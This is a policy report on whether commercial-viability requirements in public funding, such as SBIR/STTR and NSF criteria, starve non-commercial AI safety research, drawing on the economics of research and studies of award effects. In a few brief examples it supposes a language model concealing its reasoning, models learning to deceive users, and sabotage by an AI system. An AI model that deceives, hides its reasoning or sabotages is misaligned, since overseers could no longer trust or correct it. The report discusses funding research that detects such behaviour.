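# Which AI safety research survives when public funding requires commercial viability

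## What a commercial requirement asks of a research proposal

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour that developers never intended. AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories do this work, and governments pay for a share of it. But governments set up many of their research programmes to turn research into products, and those programmes often require applicants to give evidence of future sales, private investment or a paying customer.

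Some safety research easily meets a commercial requirement. A firm that can stop a bank's chatbot from leaking account details has something to sell. Non-commercial safety research could also make AI safer, but it yields no product, saving or advantage that a firm could capture. An example would be a freely available explanation of why a whole class of models misbehaves.

### Kinds of safety research, and who might pay

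In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. AI companies pay for this themselves because it makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. Robustness research is work on keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or when an attacker has designed them to make it fail. Banks, carmakers and armed forces have reasons to buy the results.

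Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including whether it will do something dangerous. Developers want them before a release, and customers may want them before a purchase. They are the core of AI assurance, a small industry of testing, monitoring and certification that gives buyers and regulators evidence about how AI systems behave. But customers won't pay for every evaluation. A hospital will pay to learn whether a diagnostic model makes mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. The likely buyers of that test are governments and the developers themselves.

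Interpretability research traces the computations inside a neural network that produce its output. A lender might pay for a tool that explains why a model turned down a loan, but the more basic project of working out how a large model represents its aims has few obvious buyers outside the companies that build such models. Multi-agent safety deals with failures that arise when many AI systems interact, such as trading programs that together set off a crash. The damage is spread across firms, so no single firm has much reason to pay, and a regulator or the operator of a shared platform is a more likely buyer. Safety by design aims to build systems that are safe because of how they are engineered, such as a controller with a mathematical proof that it never leaves a set of safe states. Makers of aircraft and medical devices can use narrow versions, but a general version for advanced AI has no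 established market.

A project's research area doesn't determine who pays for it. Two interpretability projects can use the same mathematics, but one can produce a debugging tool with a licence fee and the other a public paper.

### The American small business programmes

The clearest American example of a commercial test is a pair of programmes for small firms, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, traces them to the 1970s, when officials worried that American industry was bad at turning discoveries into sales. The officials thought small firms would take more risks than large ones and had more reason than universities to bring a result to market.

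Congress created SBIR in 1982 with four aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026): to stimulate innovation, to make more use of small businesses in meeting federal research needs, to encourage socially and economically disadvantaged people to take part in technological innovation, and to increase private-sector commercialization of federally funded research. Only the last aim is about markets. It has conflicted ever since with the aim of meeting federal research needs, which favors work on government tasks.

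Any agency with a budget of $100 million or more for extramural research and development (work done outside its own laboratories) must set aside 3.2% of that budget for SBIR. Agencies with extramural budgets of $1 billion or more must set aside a further 0.45% for STTR, which Congress added in 1992 to bring in universities and federal laboratories. Eleven agencies run SBIR programmes and six run STTR programmes. In an STTR project, the small firm must do at least 40% of the work and a non-profit research institution at least 30%.

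Agencies obligated $4.4 billion in SBIR awards and $662 million in STTR awards in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Small Business Research Programs*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in September 2026, reports a smaller total of $4.4 billion for both programmes in fiscal year 2024. The gap is probably due to a difference in counting, not a cut. For fiscal year 2023, GAO put new awards at about $4.5 billion, while CSIS put the Department of Defense alone at nearly $3 billion and roughly half of all obligations, which implies a total near $6 billion. Defense's share matters more here than the exact total, because what Defense accepts as a customer shapes about half of the programme.

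The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Research and development* section on small business, divides projects into three phases. Phase I is a small award to find out whether an idea is feasible. Phase II is a larger award to develop it, usually as far as a prototype. Phase III is the sale or further development of the result with money from outside the programme, either private funding or other federal contracts. The design depends on Phase III, but neither SBIR nor STTR pays for it. People in the field call the gap between a finished prototype and a first customer the "valley of death".

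Congress made the commercial test stricter in 1992, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It told programme administrators to assess commercial potential from Phase I onward and to consider a firm's commercial record when it applied for Phase II. Reviewers of a Phase II proposal now weigh four kinds of evidence: the firm's past success in commercializing research, Phase II funding commitments from private or other non-SBIR sources, Phase III funding commitments, and any other sign that the idea could sell.

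The U.S. Code softens the commercial requirement by defining commercialization to include producing something "for sale to or use by the Federal Government", so a firm whose only customer is, for example, the Navy can count as a commercial success. Congress also specified that "commercial applications" may include testing and evaluation of technologies for technical or weapons systems. A company that tests military AI could therefore argue that its work qualifies even if it never finds a private buyer.

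### How reviewers score commercial potential

Each agency applies the statute in its own way. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a useful example because it publishes the questions it asks applicants and, unlike the Defense Department, doesn't buy what its small firms make. In its solicitation, NSF (2026) offers up to $305,000 for a Phase I project of 6 to 18 months and up to $1.25 million for Phase II, which typically runs for two years. It expects to make about 230 Phase I awards and about 90 Phase II awards a year. A firm needs an invitation to submit a Phase I proposal, which it gets by sending a short "Project Pitch". NSF accepts at most two pitches per company per year.

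Reviewers judge every proposal on the two criteria that NSF uses as its core standards, intellectual merit (could the project advance knowledge?) and broader impacts (could it benefit society?). Small business proposals face a third, commercial potential. NSF's *SBIR/STTR Merit Review Criteria and Process* breaks it into six questions:

- whether the product, process or service addresses a significant market opportunity
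- whether the company has a lasting competitive advantage, based on its science or technology, that rivals would struggle to copy
- whether there is a compelling business model
- whether the team has the expertise, structure and experience to succeed commercially
- whether NSF's money would substantially improve the technical and commercial impact of the venture
- for Phase II only, whether Phase I laid a solid foundation

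NSF's published criteria don't assign weights to these, so an outsider can't tell how far excellent science can make up for a weak market. Before review, NSF checks that the project description has enough technical and commercial content. If fixing the description would take a major rewrite, NSF returns the proposal unreviewed.

Suppose a small company proposes a way to detect when a language model is concealing its reasoning, and plans to release the method for anyone to use. Reviewers could rate the proposal highly on intellectual merit and broader impacts. But the company would struggle to show a competitive advantage it could protect, because an open release lets competitors copy the method. To address this, it could keep the method private and sell monitoring as a service, or release the method and charge for support. The underlying research might go ahead much as before in either case,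 but other laboratories couldn't check or build on a private method, and a support business would take researchers' time.

Past sales are hardly an obstacle for most applicants, because the Small Business Administration (SBA), which coordinates the programmes, checks only frequent winners. SBA's *Performance Benchmark Requirements* (2023) sets out the rules. A firm with 16 or more Phase II awards over a ten-year window must average at least $100,000 in sales or investment per award, or hold patents equal to at least 15% of the number of awards. If it fails, it can't apply for new Phase I awards for a year. From 51 awards, patents no longer count and the required average rises to $250,000, then to $450,000 from 101 awards. Firms that miss these higher averages are limited to 20 new awards from each agency in the following year instead of being banned.

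SBA proposed a replacement in September 2026. *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026) would require a firm with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years to earn at least 33% of its revenue outside Phases I and II, rising to 50% starting with the fiscal year 2028 assessment. Other government contracts count as outside revenue. In SBA's worked example, a company fails because only $1.2 million of its $4 million in revenue over three years, or 30%, came from outside those phases. SBA scheduled the change for 15 November 2026, after a public comment period. Coughter (2026), writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, examined the award data and found only 27 firms above the 25-award threshold.

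These rules target SBIR mills, companies that live on one award after another. They rely on poor records. GAO found that firms had filed the required commercial data for less than half of their earlier awards, and SBA officials told the auditors that even if more firms filed, they wouldn't treat the data as reliable without verification. The rules barely affect a new safety start-up, which has no record to check, so the commercial test for a first-time applicant depends in practice on the reviewers' forecast of a market.

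### What changed in April 2026

The legal authority for both programmes expired on 30 September 2025, after two senators failed to agree on reforms. Joni Ernst wanted new limits and security checks written into the law at once, while Ed Markey wanted a one-year extension first. Agencies could not issue new solicitations for six months. Erin Neal, a consultant who works with small defense firms, said in an interview that the firms were "running on fumes" (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*).

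The lapse ended on 13 April 2026, when President Trump signed the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Public Law 119-83. The act extends the programmes to September 2031 without changing the set-aside percentages. Much of it concerns foreign ties and security risks, but two other parts bear on which research gets funded.

From fiscal year 2027, every agency must cap the number of proposals a firm may submit, either per year, per solicitation or per topic. Agencies may waive the cap for urgent topics, but for no more than 5% of topics in a year. Neal told Zhang that firms usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two, so an annual cap could put some of them out of business, and that senior Defense officials intended to set their cap by topic. A tight cap could also affect what firms propose, because a company that can submit only one proposal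 has good reason to choose an idea that sells over one that doesn't. The new law is too recent for anyone to have measured this effect.

The other is a new and much larger kind of Phase II award, the Strategic Breakthrough Award, worth up to $30 million per firm over at most 48 months. To qualify, a firm must have won a Phase II award before, must show through market research that its technology is an effective solution, and must at least match the award with money from elsewhere. Agencies whose required SBIR spending exceeds $100 million may make these awards and may spend up to 0.5% of their extramural research budget on them. (The Congressional Research Service gives the ceiling as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would be about a thirtieth as much, but the Act refers to the extramural budget.) Since the SBIR set-aside is 3.2% of the same budget, an agency could move nearly a sixth of its SBIR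 money into these awards. At NSF, one award of $30 million would equal a seventh of the $210 million the agency anticipates for all its small business awards.

The match can come from private capital, from funding that a government agency awards under a programme other than Phase I or II, or from both. The money has to be new and to follow from the award, so a firm can't count last year's investment round.

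Defense adds three demands. First, the technology must be ready enough for use, and a senior acquisition official must have committed to include it in a program objective memorandum, which sets out a military department's spending plans for the coming years. Second, the technology must meet a high-priority military need and be on its way into the acquisition process. Third, at least 20% of the match must be new Defense money from outside Phases I and II, which comes to at least $6 million for a $30 million award. The remaining $24 million could be private, but it could also come from Defense or another agency, so a firm could receive the largest award in the programme without any private investors.

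Congress also gave agencies a list of factors to weigh when choosing among applicants, including whether a federal customer intends to buy the technology and "whether a particular technology area is undercapitalized by private investment". The second factor could help safety research because, contrary to the usual commercial test, it makes a lack of investor interest a reason to fund. But applicants must still secure matching funds, and those in a field that investors neglect will have trouble raising them privately. In practice, they would need a second government office willing to pay.

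### Four requirements that look alike

The term "commercial requirement" covers at least four different demands, and a piece of safety research may meet one and fail another.

A commercial plan explains who would buy the result and why. Writing one takes time and uses up some of the applicant's credibility, but it requires no money. NSF's ordinary awards don't require applicants to contribute money either, and NSF forbids them to volunteer a share of the project's cost, so a well-funded firm can't gain an advantage by offering one. A safety researcher can meet the requirement for a commercial plan with a plausible account of future customers, even if that account turns out to be wrong.

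Cost share is the part of a project's cost that the recipient or other investors must pay. It demands more than a commercial plan does, because somebody has to commit funds. But those funds may come from another government office, as with the Strategic Breakthrough match, so the requirement is less commercial than it looks. Researchers whose work interests an agency but no investors might find it easier to meet than a requirement for a commercial plan.

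In research funding, "dual-use" means having both military and civilian uses, though in writing about AI risk it often means "usable for good or harm". A dual-use rule typically treats the civilian market as a way to lower the price of what the military buys, so proposals again need a sales forecast. The Technology Reinvestment Project, the main American programme of this type in the 1990s, looked for commercial viability within five years. Such a rule suits robustness work on machine vision, since cars and drones both need vision systems that work in bad weather, but it doesn't suit a study of how rival military AI systems might escalate a crisis.

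A mission test requires a project to be useful for a government task, such as defense, whether or not a market exists. As Neal told Zhang, "You're not going to sell hypersonic missiles at Walmart." Defense's requirement that a project have a place in a spending plan is a strict mission test. The statute counts government use as commercialization, so an applicant to Defense can pass the commercial test by passing the mission test. An applicant to NSF can't do this through NSF itself, and would have to persuade reviewers that another agency or a private buyer will want the product. The same tool for detecting sabotage by an AI system might therefore do well at one agency and badly at the other.

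The European Union funds both commercial and non-commercial work through a single programme, Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027. Its European Research Council funds investigators' own projects and selects them on scientific excellence alone. Its European Innovation Council backs start-ups through a scheme called the Accelerator, where evaluators consider market prospects much as NSF's do, and the EU may also buy a stake in the company. Applicants are expected to share more of the cost as projects approach the market. The EU can cover all eligible costs of a research and innovation action, but normally no more than 70% of a profit-making firm's costs in an innovation action, which is closer to a product. A European interpretability group with nothing to sell can therefore still apply for funding within the same programme, and an American university group can apply for NSF's ordinary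 research grants, though the amount of money available through each route differs from place to place.

### When a field counts as starved

It is hard to show that commercial tests deprive non-commercial safety research of funding. A rejected proposal is weak evidence, since most funders reject most of the proposals they receive. Commercial tests systematically deprive this research of funding only if three conditions hold at once.

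To affect research, a commercial requirement has to change what funders select or what researchers propose. Reviewers may mark down proposals with no market, and award records would then show few projects of that kind. Researchers may also read the criteria before applying and drop an idea or present it as a product. Award records can't show the dropped ideas. Presenting an idea as a product is a loss only if the research itself changes, and the team may go on to do the same work under a more saleable title.

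A commercial requirement eliminates research only if other funders also decline to support it. SBIR and STTR together take 3.65% of the extramural research budgets of the largest agencies. The rest is not subject to their rules, though some of it carries tests of its own. Philanthropies and AI companies also pay for safety research, and if they fund what the small business programmes turn away, the commercial test only changes who funds a project. The set-aside does reduce the money available for other research, which is one reason universities have opposed raising it. Kate Hudson of the Association of American Universities told Zhang that higher education has historically been against larger set-asides.

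Finally, a shortage is serious only if the missing research would have reduced a real risk and nobody is likely to produce it some other way in time. Some projects go unfunded because they are weak or because another group has already done them. This condition is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires estimating the value of results that don't exist.

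## What economic theory predicts for safety research

Inventors and firms tend to work on what they expect to be profitable, as Richard Nelson noted in "The Economics of Invention" (1959), a survey of the early literature. His "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", published the same year, examines the research that this motive leaves out. Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed what is still the standard economic argument for public funding of science: a firm that can't capture the value of a result will spend too little on producing it. Appropriability is the economic term for how much of a result's value its producer can capture as income.

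### Results that nobody can own

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons why a market would pay for too little research. Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against its failure, because an insured firm would have less reason to try hard. The firm that pays for a result captures only part of its value. Once a result exists, any number of people can use it at almost no extra cost, so charging for it keeps some of them away.

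Capturing the value is difficult partly because information is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents solve this only partly. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent holder might charge manufacturers who use the metal for that reason. But another inventor could use the result to try chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could settle what that inventor owes.

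Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose output serves only as an input to more research. A firm can usually profit from this research only by keeping the results from others, which slows everyone else's work.

Suppose an AI company discovers why a class of models learns to deceive users. If it publishes the discovery, its rivals can repair their own models without paying for the research. Keeping the discovery secret may win it customers, but leaves its rivals' models unrepaired. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes requiring AI companies to release small versions of their largest models, applies Arrow's reasoning to the earlier step of giving outside researchers access to a model, which they need before they can produce safety results that its maker and others could use.

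Even a perfect patent wouldn't let a firm earn the full value of its safety research, because a patent holder earns only what customers will pay, and many of the people the research protects aren't customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears the harm but has no dealings with the company that built the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, gives this example and warns that companies have less incentive to reduce harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A small firm applying for a grant could answer worries about copying with a licensing plan, but the plan wouldn't bring in revenue from the bystanders its research protects.

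In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition rewards companies for fixing frequent failures that annoy customers, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, because these failures slow sales. It does not reliably reward them for preventing rare catastrophes. Trout also suspects that companies undersupply exploratory research, such as work on systems with mathematical safety guarantees, because it has high upfront costs and others can use the results. Trout works for an AI insurance company and uses the argument to support compulsory insurance, but the point about costs and spillovers holds whether or not insurance is the right remedy.

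Markets can underinvest even in preventing ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. They generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each firm gains partly by taking profit from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its fees recover only part of what its safety work is worth to everyone else. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, but it suggests that the market is most likely to underfund safety work that benefits many firms at once.

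However, a company that releases a dangerous model may lose its users' trust. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that this reputational risk could give firms a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so theory gives reason to expect a shortage but not a way to estimate its size. There could be a shortage even if AI companies do some safety research, because a company stops spending when the next dollar would return only a dollar to it. If the research also helps outsiders, that dollar would return more than a dollar to society.

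Research without a buyer can still be practical. Most modern research, including research at universities, is in fields such as oncology and computer science that set out to solve practical problems. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson admitted that in 1959 he had partly accepted the common idea that basic researchers take little interest in applications. Much non-commercial safety research also addresses practical problems, for example by testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

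### Rewarding only what a funder can measure

Commercial tests can also change what researchers do after they win money. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their example was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Such pay could improve basic skills, but it could also draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

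Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, as long as the worker does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ measures how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how much harder further effort on task 2 becomes as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

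Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finished on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done without care is worthless, a flat fee is better than a bonus for speed, as long as the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

A safety start-up with an SBIR award is in a similar position. SBA's benchmarks for frequent winners reward sales, investment and patents, but not publishing a failed experiment or helping another laboratory repeat a test. The theory predicts that the start-up will neglect these tasks if they compete with selling. This can happen without any cheating if a founder spends a free afternoon calling a customer instead of writing up a failed experiment. But if customers report failures that the researchers would not have found alone, selling helps the research, and a commercial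 reward could increase both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. For a government, this suggests one programme that funds products and judges them by sales, and another that funds public safety results without a sales test. A single programme that required both from every applicant would tend to produce sales at the expense of public safety results. But the separate public programme would rely on researchers to do useful work without a financial target, and supporters of commercial tests doubt that they will.

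### When research should leave the university

Firms did more than 22% of American basic research, as the National Science Foundation defines it, between 1993 and 1997. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, took this as a sign that the difficulty of capturing the returns from research doesn't by itself explain why some research belongs in universities. In their model, a firm can buy and own an idea at any stage, but universities still have a role because scientists value the freedom to choose their own work.

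In the model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product worth V. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that doesn't advance the product. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α. A university lets the scientist choose and pays a wage of R. A firm insists on the practical approach but must pay R + (1 − α)z, where z is the compensation a scientist needs for doing the less appealing work.

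With one scientist at the final stage, the expected payoffs are:

- in a firm, pV − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university, αpV − R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − α)(pV − z), so the firm does better whenever pV is greater than z. At earlier stages, V is replaced by the value of reaching the next stage, which is smaller because the later stages may fail. The firm's advantage therefore shrinks as the research gets further from the market, and in a long enough project the university can do better. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first is worth about $10 million, and the difference between an academic and a commercial salary starts to matter.

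Aghion and colleagues also give an example of a firm taking over too soon. The project has eight stages, and the best plan keeps the first three in a university, which gives a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, mainly because the firm hires too few scientists for the early work. The example exaggerates the gap by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers that put the pay cut for research freedom at only roughly 20% to 30%.

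In an extended version of the model, scientists who take the alternative approach sometimes start new lines of research. A firm ignores these lines if they are too far from a marketable product, even when they would be worth pursuing at academic wages. Aghion and colleagues therefore expect an idea to lead to more new lines of research in a university than in a firm. They cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its main line of business, but they call this evidence suggestive and not a sharp test.

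A commercial test at the feasibility stage resembles an early transfer to a firm, because it requires a product plan while researchers are still working out what the problem is. This could help a robustness method two years from sale but hurt a theory of multi-agent failure ten years from any use.

However, the model assumes that the research eventually leads to a marketable product. For non-commercial safety research, V is close to zero for a firm even at the last stage, so no firm will take over the work. A government or charity therefore has to pay for the final stages too, and these need more direction than universities usually give. A mission test could provide that direction by tying late-stage funding to a government task.

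### The additionality paradox

Additionality is the extent to which a grant causes work that would not have happened without it. Commercial tests make additionality hard to achieve because a large market, an experienced team and interested investors all raise a proposal's score but also make it more likely that somebody else would have paid for the project.

The economist Scott Wallsten later reported this kind of crowding out among SBIR winners, whose awards appeared to replace their own research spending. In the 1990s, officials at the Technology Reinvestment Project had difficulty judging whether companies would have done the work without the federal money.

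The paradox has exceptions. Arrow's analysis explains why a good project might not find investors, since its founders may be unable to prove that their idea works without giving it away. A grant could make a large difference to such a firm even though its product would sell. NSF can identify these firms by asking how much its money would improve a venture. The Strategic Breakthrough factor for fields that investors neglect can also help identify them.

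An invented example shows how much a grant's value depends on whether the project would have gone ahead without it. A funder has $2 million and four proposals that cost $1 million each. Each project has a social value s, in arbitrary units, if people use the result, and a probability q of going ahead without the grant. The grant then adds a value of s(1 − q). The last two columns allow for the chance that nobody uses the result.

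| Project | Social value if used (s) | Chance it happens anyway (q) | Value added, s(1 − q) | Chance of use | Value added × chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail product | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Robustness test suite | 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.47 |
| Interpretability tool | 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Theory of multi-agent failure | 5 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

The guardrail, software that blocks harmful outputs, has the clearest market, followed by the test suite. A funder that ranks projects by commercial viability would therefore choose these two, which together add 2.7 if people use every result. The tool and the theory would have added 7.95, almost three times as much. The guardrail is a particularly poor choice because it would probably have gone ahead without the grant.

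The result changes when we account for use. The guardrail and test suite now add 2.01, while the interpretability tool and theory add only 1.435. Selecting on additionality alone would favor the theory, which comes last in the final column. The best pair is the test suite and the interpretability tool, which add 2.43, and a commercial ranking selects only one of them.

Small changes in the estimates can reverse these choices. If the guardrail had a 60% chance of happening anyway instead of 80%, it would add 1.08 and overtake the interpretability tool, and the commercial ranking would pick the best pair. If the theory's chance of use rose from 10% to just over 20%, the theory would replace the interpretability tool. No reviewer can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance for work not yet done. So two people who agree about the value of safety research can still disagree about commercial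 tests because they guess differently about q and use.

The table also treats the projects as separate, which probably understates the value of the theory. The makers of the test suite might use the theory to decide what to test for, but that benefit would appear in the test suite's row. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing research, stresses that open, exploratory research guides companies' own applied work in this way.

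### What commercial tests get right

A commercial test imposes some discipline on researchers. Without one, they may work on puzzles that interest only other researchers, which is the main drawback of academic freedom in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Requiring a firm to pay part of the cost adds to the discipline, because a firm with its own money in a project has more reason to drop it if it is failing. Arrow likened government contracts that cover all of a firm's costs to insurance, which can make people careless, and noted that insurers respond by making customers bear part of the loss.

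Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, gave an example in a comment on Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps tested them and gave the winner a production contract. Later, the Air Force chose between designs on paper and usually reimbursed the companies for preparing them. This gave the companies a reason to promise too much, and the winner faced no more competition. But Hitch also noted that by then a new aircraft or missile could cost $500 million to $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk. Small safety laboratories also face development costs larger than they can risk, though the sums are much smaller.

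Customers can also show researchers what they have missed. Nelson's study of the transistor describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company, built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Similarly, a safety team whose monitoring tool runs in a hospital or a bank will see failures that no laboratory test produced.

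Having a customer also makes it more likely that someone will use the result. The guardrail's high chance of use is an advantage, and a funder that ignores it could end up with good papers that nobody uses. But research can be used without being sold, since a regulator can require a test and other developers can adopt a free method. Arrow's point about prices suggests that a free method should reach more users than an equally good one with a licence fee, provided that somebody maintains it.

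Finally, commercial projects can bring in private money. Suppose investors in the invented example pay half the cost of the guardrail and the test suite. The two projects then need only $1 million of public money, leaving $1 million for the interpretability tool. The three together add 2.97, more than any pair could. This works only if the investors wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on safety. The additionality paradox also applies here, because investors willing to pay half the cost might have been willing to pay all of it.

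### Predictions that data could refute

If the additionality paradox is strong, firms with excellent commercial prospects should do almost as well when they narrowly miss an award as when they win one. Awards should make the most difference to firms that have trouble raising money elsewhere. If awards helped firms with easy access to investors just as much, that would be evidence against the paradox.

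If commercial tests screen out work that mainly benefits rivals or bystanders, the award records should contain many security and monitoring tools but few studies of how AI systems fail when they interact. Many such studies would suggest that reviewers are willing to fund work despite a weak market. The safety research that AI companies publish should also focus more on problems that affect their products. If they publish just as much on harms to outsiders, a company's ability to capture the benefits of its research matters less than Arrow's argument implies.

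The multitask argument predicts that researchers who move from open grants to commercial funding will publish less and share fewer of their tools. If the same people share at least as much as before, selling and public research help each other. Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that an idea will lead to work on a wider range of topics if it starts in a university than if a firm owns it. Patent and citation records could show whether this happens.

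Supporters of commercial tests also predict that results from programmes without such a test will more often go unused. If companies and government agencies adopt those results about as often as commercial ones, then the low chances of use in the invented example should be higher, and the best argument for a commercial ranking fails.

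## What winning a small business award causes

Firms that win SBIR awards often go on to grow, patent and raise money, but agencies try to pick firms that would have done so anyway. To measure what an award causes, economists have to compare winners with equally promising firms that didn't win. Four studies published between 1999 and 2025 tried to make this comparison, with increasingly careful methods. Their results are also relevant to the additionality paradox.

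### Two early studies that disagreed

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared winners from the programme's first years with similar firms that had no award. The winners grew significantly faster over a decade and were more likely to attract venture capital (money that investment funds put into young firms in return for shares). But winners did better only in regions where venture capitalists were already active, and firms with several awards did no better than firms with one. Sabrina Howell, a finance economist at New York University, added in a summary presented to the National Academies that the gains went only to firms with no earlier awards.

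This pattern fits better with certification, in which investors take an award as a sign that government experts have reviewed and approved the firm. Such a sign is useful only where there are investors to notice it, and repeating it adds little. The money itself explains the pattern less well, because firms far from any investors should have needed it most. If certification is the main benefit, an award won't do much for safety research that no investor wants to fund.

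Lerner could match firms only on characteristics that appear in data, such as size and industry, but reviewers also read the proposals. If they picked the firms with better technology, those firms might have grown faster even without an award, and Lerner's estimate of the award's effect would include that difference.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to remove this bias. Agencies must spend their whole SBIR budget, so a firm that applies to an agency with a large budget has a better chance of winning, regardless of its quality. Wallsten used the budgets to predict how many awards each of 513 firms would win between 1990 and 1992, then estimated the effect of those predicted awards on employment and research spending. Firms with more awards had more employees in a simple comparison, but Wallsten found no effect on employment when using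 the budget method.

Each Phase II award, worth about $500,000, came with a drop of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending. The government seemed to be paying for work the firms would otherwise have paid for themselves. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, a magazine article about the study, Wallsten blamed the programme's selection criteria, which resemble a private investor's.

Wallsten also thought that how officials judged the programme made this worse. In 1992 GAO noted that Defense tried harder than other agencies to use SBIR for its own missions, but that fewer of its projects reached the market. GAO asked whether Defense should put more emphasis on private sales. Wallsten pointed out that a Defense manager could earn a better evaluation by funding safer projects that were more likely to sell, even if they needed the money less.

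The spending estimate is shaky, though. It comes from just 81 firms, all publicly traded, because only such firms have to disclose what they spend on research. The statistics in Wallsten's article imply a 95% confidence interval from about $70,000 to about $990,000 of lost private spending per award, so a dollar of public money might have displaced anywhere from 14 cents to nearly two dollars. Crowding out should also be unusually strong among publicly traded firms, because they can raise money by selling shares and most SBIR firms can't. The budget method has a weakness too, because firms that apply to Defense, with its large budget, may differ from firms that apply to a small agency.

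Wallsten suggested a better test, in which agencies could release the names of firms that nearly won and researchers could compare them with winners that had similar scores. He doubted that this was politically feasible.

### Energy start-ups just above and below the line

Howell later obtained that kind of data from the Department of Energy. The data cover applications and rankings from 1995 to 2013 in two applied programmes, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil energy (Department of Energy, 2019). The department ranks the applicants in each competition and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last firm to win is usually much like the first firm to lose, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the award. Economists call comparing firms on either side of a cutoff regression discontinuity.

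*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that a Phase I award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. Revenue also rose, and according to a National Academies review of the study, patents weighted by citations rose by at least 30%.

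Firms that had more trouble raising money gained more, as the additionality paradox predicts. Howell concluded that certification probably didn't explain the results. Firms seem to have used the money to build prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. This is more encouraging for safety start-ups than Lerner's reading, because even a firm that investors don't yet understand can use a grant to show that its idea works.

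Howell reported in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the larger Phase II awards, of about $1 million, had no measurable effect except a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II. Firms whose prototypes worked tended to go to private investors instead of returning to the government, which left Phase II with weaker applicants.

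Howell's and Wallsten's results conflict less than they first appear to. Wallsten studied Phase II awards and measured research spending among firms with access to the stock market. Howell found the large effects in Phase I, among young private firms, where on average the awards did not crowd out private money.

At the Department of Energy, the awards made the most difference before firms could show the sales and investor commitments that Phase II reviewers look for. The new Strategic Breakthrough Awards instead put more money into firms that have already won a Phase II award. No one has had time to study their effects yet, but Howell's Phase II results are a reason to doubt that the extra money will cause much extra research.

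The method measures the award's effect on firms that scored near the cutoff, not on the best or worst applicants. Most energy start-ups hope to sell something eventually, so the study provides little evidence about research that will never have a buyer.

### The Air Force lets firms choose the problem

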